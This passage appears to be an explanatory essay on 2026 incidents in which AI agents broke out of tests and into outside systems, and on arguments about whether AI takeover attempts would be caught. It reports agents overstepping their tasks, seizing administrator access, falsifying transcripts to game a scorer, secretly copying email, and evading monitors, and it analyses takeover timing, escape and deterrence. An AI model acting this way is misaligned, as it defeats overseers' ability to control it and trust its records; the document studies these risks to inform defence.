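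The 19 July alert, at 12:03 UTC, came from a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. The agents' activity at Hugging Face had not made OpenAI suspect them. After the alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring software, and gained full control of one of its machines. A human response within an afternoon is respectable by the standards of company security, but it left these agents time for several more steps.

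The two companies had at least five chances to act, counting the May sighting, the three OpenAI alerts and the signals at Hugging Face. They acted on three, but the action on 5 July did not keep the agents out for long. Defenders therefore stopped an attack only twice, both times after the agents had taken credentials. This supports the intruder's dilemma as a description of how often attackers expose themselves, but not the stronger claim that a defender who notices an attacker once has won.

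OpenAI now runs monitors that read models' reasoning and actions during tests, and says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents often stated their plans in their reasoning, but OpenAI made this judgement after learning what to look for. The June alert shows that a warning can reach the right people without leading to a shutdown. OpenAI has therefore asked its staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false.

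Monitors depend on accurate records, and the agents tried to falsify theirs, wrongly believing that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misstated small parts of what an agent had done. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. If so, the misleading transcripts did not damage the records that mattered most for detection.

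### Other break-ins

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an earlier case in which hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. By its estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September from activity on its own service, banned the accounts and warned affected organisations.

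The attackers used the same AI service for every target, so Anthropic, like the dog in the burglary example, had a chance to notice attacks that the victims might have missed. That protection disappears if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. It also depends on the company watching its own agents, including the ones it runs in tests.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, months before the disclosure. OpenAI learned only in August 2026 that agents had gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people.

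| Case | How far the agents got | Who noticed, and how | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Broke into a few of about thirty targets and stole data | Anthropic, from activity on its own service | Noticed in mid-September; announced in November |
| OpenAI's software server, June–July 2026 | Administrator control | OpenAI, from a monitoring alert and later a server failure | First alert within about a day; action after nine days |
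| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Administrator access to several groups of machines; copied private code and data | Hugging Face, from AI-assisted monitoring | About two and a half days |
| The same attack, seen from OpenAI | As above | OpenAI, while investigating a separate alert | Nine days to connect it with its own agents |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Access to the portal | OpenAI learned of it in August | About two months |
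| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it in July | Up to about three months before disclosure |

The times in the table don't all measure the same thing. The espionage entry, for example, gives dates rather than the length of the intrusion, and the last entry ends with a public announcement, which may have come well after the discovery. But the party best able to observe an agent was not always the first to know what it had done. Hugging Face found the attack on its own machines before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

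AI has since played a part in attacks on governments too. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack made some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. Such cases are hard to compare with the tests because "AI-assisted" could mean that a person asked a chatbot for help with one step or that an agent carried out nearly the whole attack.

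### Passing a test and keeping power

The July attack came closer to the stages of a takeover than any simulation had. The agents planned together, gained access to other people's systems and obtained computing resources. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's server. But the agents were trying to pass a test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the hacking tasks.

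The two investigations disagree somewhat about why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had a way to generate the answers but feared that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never implemented such a check. On either account, the agents had no use for Hugging Face once the tests were over.

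The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and many joined it anyway. This is evidence that a model can go well beyond its instructions without wanting power. It is weaker evidence about how a model that did want power would behave, since such a model might avoid risks that these agents took for a test score. Activity on the message board fell when many agents' runs ended on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off the attack. An AI trying to keep power would have to survive that kind of interruption.

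Because safeguards were missing, these cases are limited evidence about AI systems in ordinary use. After the break-in, OpenAI ran a new test of how often agents would attack the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents had the instructions and controls that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The figures are OpenAI's own, and some of the experiments are preliminary. They are also weak evidence about an attacker who removes the safeguards or a model that has learned to hide its intentions.

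The investigations also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that the agents were often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say almost none of what it removed was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's separate account of what its staff knew and when.

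The largest gap in this evidence is the break-ins that nobody noticed. Mandiant's figures have the same gap, but it may matter more for agents, because the known cases came to light partly through the agents' carelessness. The OpenAI agents sent tens of thousands of messages and used one server until it crashed, which prompted the investigation of 5 July. A smaller group that sent fewer messages might have kept its administrator accounts for much longer.

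## Would an AI attacker get more than one attempt?

After OpenAI rebuilt its software server in July 2026, its agents failed three times to reach the internet, then found another way out within two days. The failed attempts had no consequences for them. Most human hackers can also try again with few consequences, although defenders learn from whatever the hackers reuse, as Lockheed Martin's analysts did.

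Multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage of an attack gives the attacker's chance of success on a single attempt. How reassuring a low figure is depends on how many attempts there will be and how the chance changes between them.

### Adding up a 1% chance

If each takeover attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

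If an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success and defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to no more than 2% however long the attacker persists. If each attempt instead comes from a new generation of models with twice the previous chance, the chance that at least one of the first seven attempts succeeds is 82%. Much of that comes from the seventh attempt, which has a 64% chance by itself, while the first six together have a 51% chance.

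| Attempts so far | Chance stays at 1% | Falls by a tenth after each failure | Halves after each failure | Doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 7 | 6.8% | 5.1% | 2% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 2% | – |

The third column is encouraging, because cutting the attacker's chance by only a tenth after each failure keeps its total chance of success below 10%, however many times it tries. Unfortunately, new models can raise the attacker's chance while defenders lower it. If new models double it and defenders halve it, it stays at 1% per attempt, as in the second column.

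People can also prevent further attempts by shutting down all systems of the attacker's kind. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of persuading people to shut the systems down, the attacker eventually succeeds about 2% of the time. If the chance of a shutdown is only 10%, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time.

These sums assume that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The 1% may instead reflect uncertainty about a fact that is the same for every attempt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every power grid has a certain flaw, and that an attack on the grids always works if the flaw exists and never works otherwise. A hundred attempts would then have the same 1% chance of success as a single attempt.

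### Who gets to try again

A developer that catches a model trying to seize power can retrain, withdraw or delete it, so that model may get only one attempt, but humanity could still face many. The developer may be running thousands of copies, though they are likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. Other companies also have models, and every model has successors. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By 1 December, AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

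Even a single agent can make many small attempts with little risk to itself. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes what the security company NewCore found when two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried to get into its employees' email, calendars and other accounts. They made 31 attempts in five days, and none reached any employee data. One owner told the bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever connected to. NewCore sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in such stories. An agent can keep trying like this because nobody deletes it for asking to read a calendar, but a failed attempt to take over a power grid would be much riskier for it.

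### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one attempt. He says developers must get alignment right, meaning they must give an AI goals that are safe for people, on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. One of his examples is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but they can't learn from an error that kills everyone.

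He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, because they could find out which ideas work. In his view, most of the danger comes from having no retries.

This makes the sceptic's position harder to defend than the table suggests. Yudkowsky argues that researchers may learn the wrong lessons from failures before the critical try, because some problems appear only in very capable systems. An AI cannot mislead its programmers by behaving well until it is clever enough to think of doing so. If that problem comes about halfway through the order in which problems appear, around half of the others will first appear after it. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, and their solutions would have to keep working in a much more capable system.

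Christiano and other alignment researchers have objected that this framing undervalues ordinary trial and error on systems that can't kill anyone. The events of July 2026 give this objection some support. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done, so at least a crude form of deception appeared in systems that people survived and could study. Researchers still disagree about whether a remedy for crude deception would work on a subtle kind.

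### The rash attack first

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, gave the fullest argument that humanity will get useful failures first. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the monsters before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. If many AIs are secretly planning a takeover, titotal argued, the one that most overestimates its chances will attack first, probably fail, and alert everybody to the rest. Such a failure is a warning shot.

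titotal illustrated this with a simulation. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds of them fall between eight and twelve. The first attack usually comes after about 3.8 years. Each AI is as likely to guess too low as too high, which means that the first attack comes late enough only if every AI has guessed at least ten. With ten AIs that happens once in 1,024 times, and with three, once in eight.

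In another version, developers release the AIs over five years. Later models need less preparation and estimate more accurately how much they need. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that attacked 7.6 years too early. titotal also found conditions under which the AIs would win. If the earliest models think they need about a century to prepare, even the rash ones are still preparing when far more capable models arrive.

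titotal called all of this speculation and warned against taking the numbers seriously. The most doubtful assumption is that the AIs make independent errors. Models with similar training might all misjudge their chances in the same way, and a thousand AIs with one shared estimate would count as a single guess. An attack that comes too early may also succeed, because an AI that attacks after eight years of the ten it needs could still have a fair chance.

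titotal accepted that the argument fails if an AI can go from harmless to unbeatable almost overnight, but considered that extremely unlikely. To the objection that a feeble attack might reassure people, titotal answered that a series of attacks, each a little stronger than the last, would convince nearly anyone. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power although its death toll was surprisingly low.

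A warning also has to come early enough. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which the AI openly went rogue and governments unplugged every server. The human side still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a way to rebuild its power. A game shows only what its players find believable, but this one does identify escape as a stage that matters, because turning off the original doesn't stop an escaped copy from trying again.

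### Acting early or waiting

Yudkowsky expects a hostile AI to show no sign of its aims until it is almost certain to win, because it loses little by waiting. In a 2025 podcast for 80,000 Hours, the interviewer Rob Wiblin argued the opposite to Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on AI governance. Companies replace their models every few months, Wiblin said, so a model with unusual goals may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning, perhaps one in 10,000. Ord agreed, and said the older argument assumed that the AI could wait a long time and remain the same AI. Barten and Martin quote the idea as Ord's, although the words were mostly Wiblin's.

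Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance in a year. If there is a 10% chance that it will still be running then, waiting gives it a 5% chance of success, so it should wait. If there is only a 1% chance, waiting gives it a 0.5% chance of success, so it should act now. A model that expected its successor to share its goals could wait in either case, because the successor would have the better odds. Rapid replacement therefore produces warning shots only if the successor's goals are different, or if the old model believes they are.

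Ord added that a model with a short life might want something smaller, such as control of the laboratory for a couple of weeks to raise its own reward. Barten and Martin likewise think an AI that doesn't fully understand its situation might pursue an aim well short of takeover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about a test scorer fit this description better than that of an AI planning a takeover.

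He was much less confident than titotal about how people would respond. They might find a clumsy attempt endearing, like a toddler's lie. If every safeguard worked and staff caught the AI at once, the public would hear about both the escape attempt and the company's success in stopping it, but might remember only the success.

An AI that thinks strategically will wait longer if monitoring is good, so the first attempt anyone sees may come from a stronger system, when the monitors have fallen behind. Some philosophers argue that if a failure is certain to happen, and is worse the later it comes, safety measures that merely delay it do harm. This argument depends on the failure being certain. If good monitoring also prevents some attempts altogether, or gives people time to improve an AI's goals, the delay may be worthwhile.

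The two camps are partly talking about different systems. titotal may be right that flawed AIs will attack and fail, and Yudkowsky may still be right that nobody gets a second try with the first AI strong enough to win. They disagree about how much people can learn from the flawed AIs, and whether people will use the time before a stronger one arrives.

### Attackers who fear being caught

Monitoring could also deter an attacker from starting at all. Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to monitor AI hardware, argued this in a 2026 essay about keeping attackers in a dilemma. The essay responds to the view that attackers usually have the advantage, so everyone does best to strike first and only a dominant power can keep the peace. People cooperate every day without police beside them, partly because cheats expect others to find out.

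The essay borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell considered people who carry out a joint computation without fully trusting one another. Cryptographers had usually assumed that a dishonest participant either follows the rules while trying to learn too much or will break any rule. A covert adversary is in between, and cheats only if the risk of being caught is low enough. Aumann and Lindell measured a system's protection by its deterrence factor, ε, which means that if a participant cheats with probability p, the others catch him with probability at least ε × p.

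In the simplest case, a cheat gains G if he gets away with it and loses L if someone catches him. Cheating pays when

(1 − ε) × G > ε × L, or ε < G ÷ (G + L)

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter an attacker who stands to gain as much as he could lose, but defenders need a 99% chance if he could gain 99 times what he could lose.

By this formula, a takeover looks hard to deter, because the prize is enormous and an AI that expects its developer to delete it soon has little to lose. titotal describes the extreme case of an AI that wants the prize so much that it would accept odds of a million to one against success. Deterrence would work better if developers could give an AI something to lose, for instance by keeping well-behaved models running, or if the AI's goals were modest enough that a secure, limited role would satisfy it.

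Cankaya's answer is to make detection more likely as the attack grows, building on Bejtlich's remark that people are more likely to notice a bigger incident. Every member of a conspiracy can also expose it, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance. Cankaya adds that defenders can keep attackers unsure how much defenders can detect. That works as long as the attacker believes defenders can detect a fair amount, and an overconfident attacker may not believe this.

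Cankaya acknowledges that deterrence has limits even among humans, since some people act from spite or misjudge what they stand to gain. A more serious objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that the theory fails against superintelligence because it assumes that the victims survive the attack, can punish the attacker, and can watch everywhere the attacker might go. A superintelligent AI wouldn't need collaborators who could betray it. It might first move some of its resources out of its rivals' sight, perhaps underground or into space, build more as fast as it could, and strike once it had a new weapon. The commenter thought deterrence might work for a while among AIs of roughly human ability, particularly if they agreed to help stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

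The objection is strong for an AI that already has hidden factories. But the AI has to get them first, and while it is moving equipment underground, it still has something to lose if people notice. Deterrence would therefore have to work during the access and resources stages of a takeover, when monitoring can still help.

### Pauses, lawsuits and repairs

The incidents of 2026 partly test whether defenders learn. They show how companies and governments responded to a fairly clear warning that did little harm, but not how people would respond to a failed takeover, because the agents weren't trying to take power.

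In September, about two months after agents had escaped through the rebuilt server, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models, its second training pause since July, according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

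During those days OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. They found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it restarted. It also barred internet access during training. Learning of this kind lowers an attacker's chance next time. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, so the repair protected other companies too. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but had not released a new version.

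OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a trial review earlier in the year by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this.

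Fixing one fault can also cause another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after losing the earlier part of its working record, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections. If so, training to reduce one danger had created another. OpenAI did report the case within a few weeks.

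Governments moved more slowly, and mostly through the courts. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable. In mid-November California sued OpenAI. According to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), the state accuses the company of ignoring earlier warnings and alleges that it admitted to at least 80 cases in which agents exceeded their limits. OpenAI rejects the accusations and points to its new safeguards and published reports. Daily Caller News Foundation counts a dozen states suing. Lawsuits could make carelessness more expensive for every developer, but they may take years, and companies will release many more models in that time.

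In the Hindustan Times article, computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the July attack a significant loss of control and warns that something similar could happen in financial markets. The newspaper adds that AI companies keep calling for a slower pace without following through. OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release are exceptions. An 11-day pause may be long enough to repair a server, but it is very short for understanding why models behave as they do.

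The number of incidents doesn't show whether the danger is rising or falling. In October OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of them critical but did not find or disclose them until months later. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Parekh, citing Axios, says OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Part of the increase comes from companies searching old records, which is a form of learning. The rest could come from more agents, more capable agents or worse safeguards.

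Other developers can learn from an incident only when they hear about it. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026, collected by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The median time from an agent's first harmful act to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. These figures leave out incidents that companies never made public. If developers replace their models every few months, one could finish training its next model before it learns what went wrong with a competitor's.
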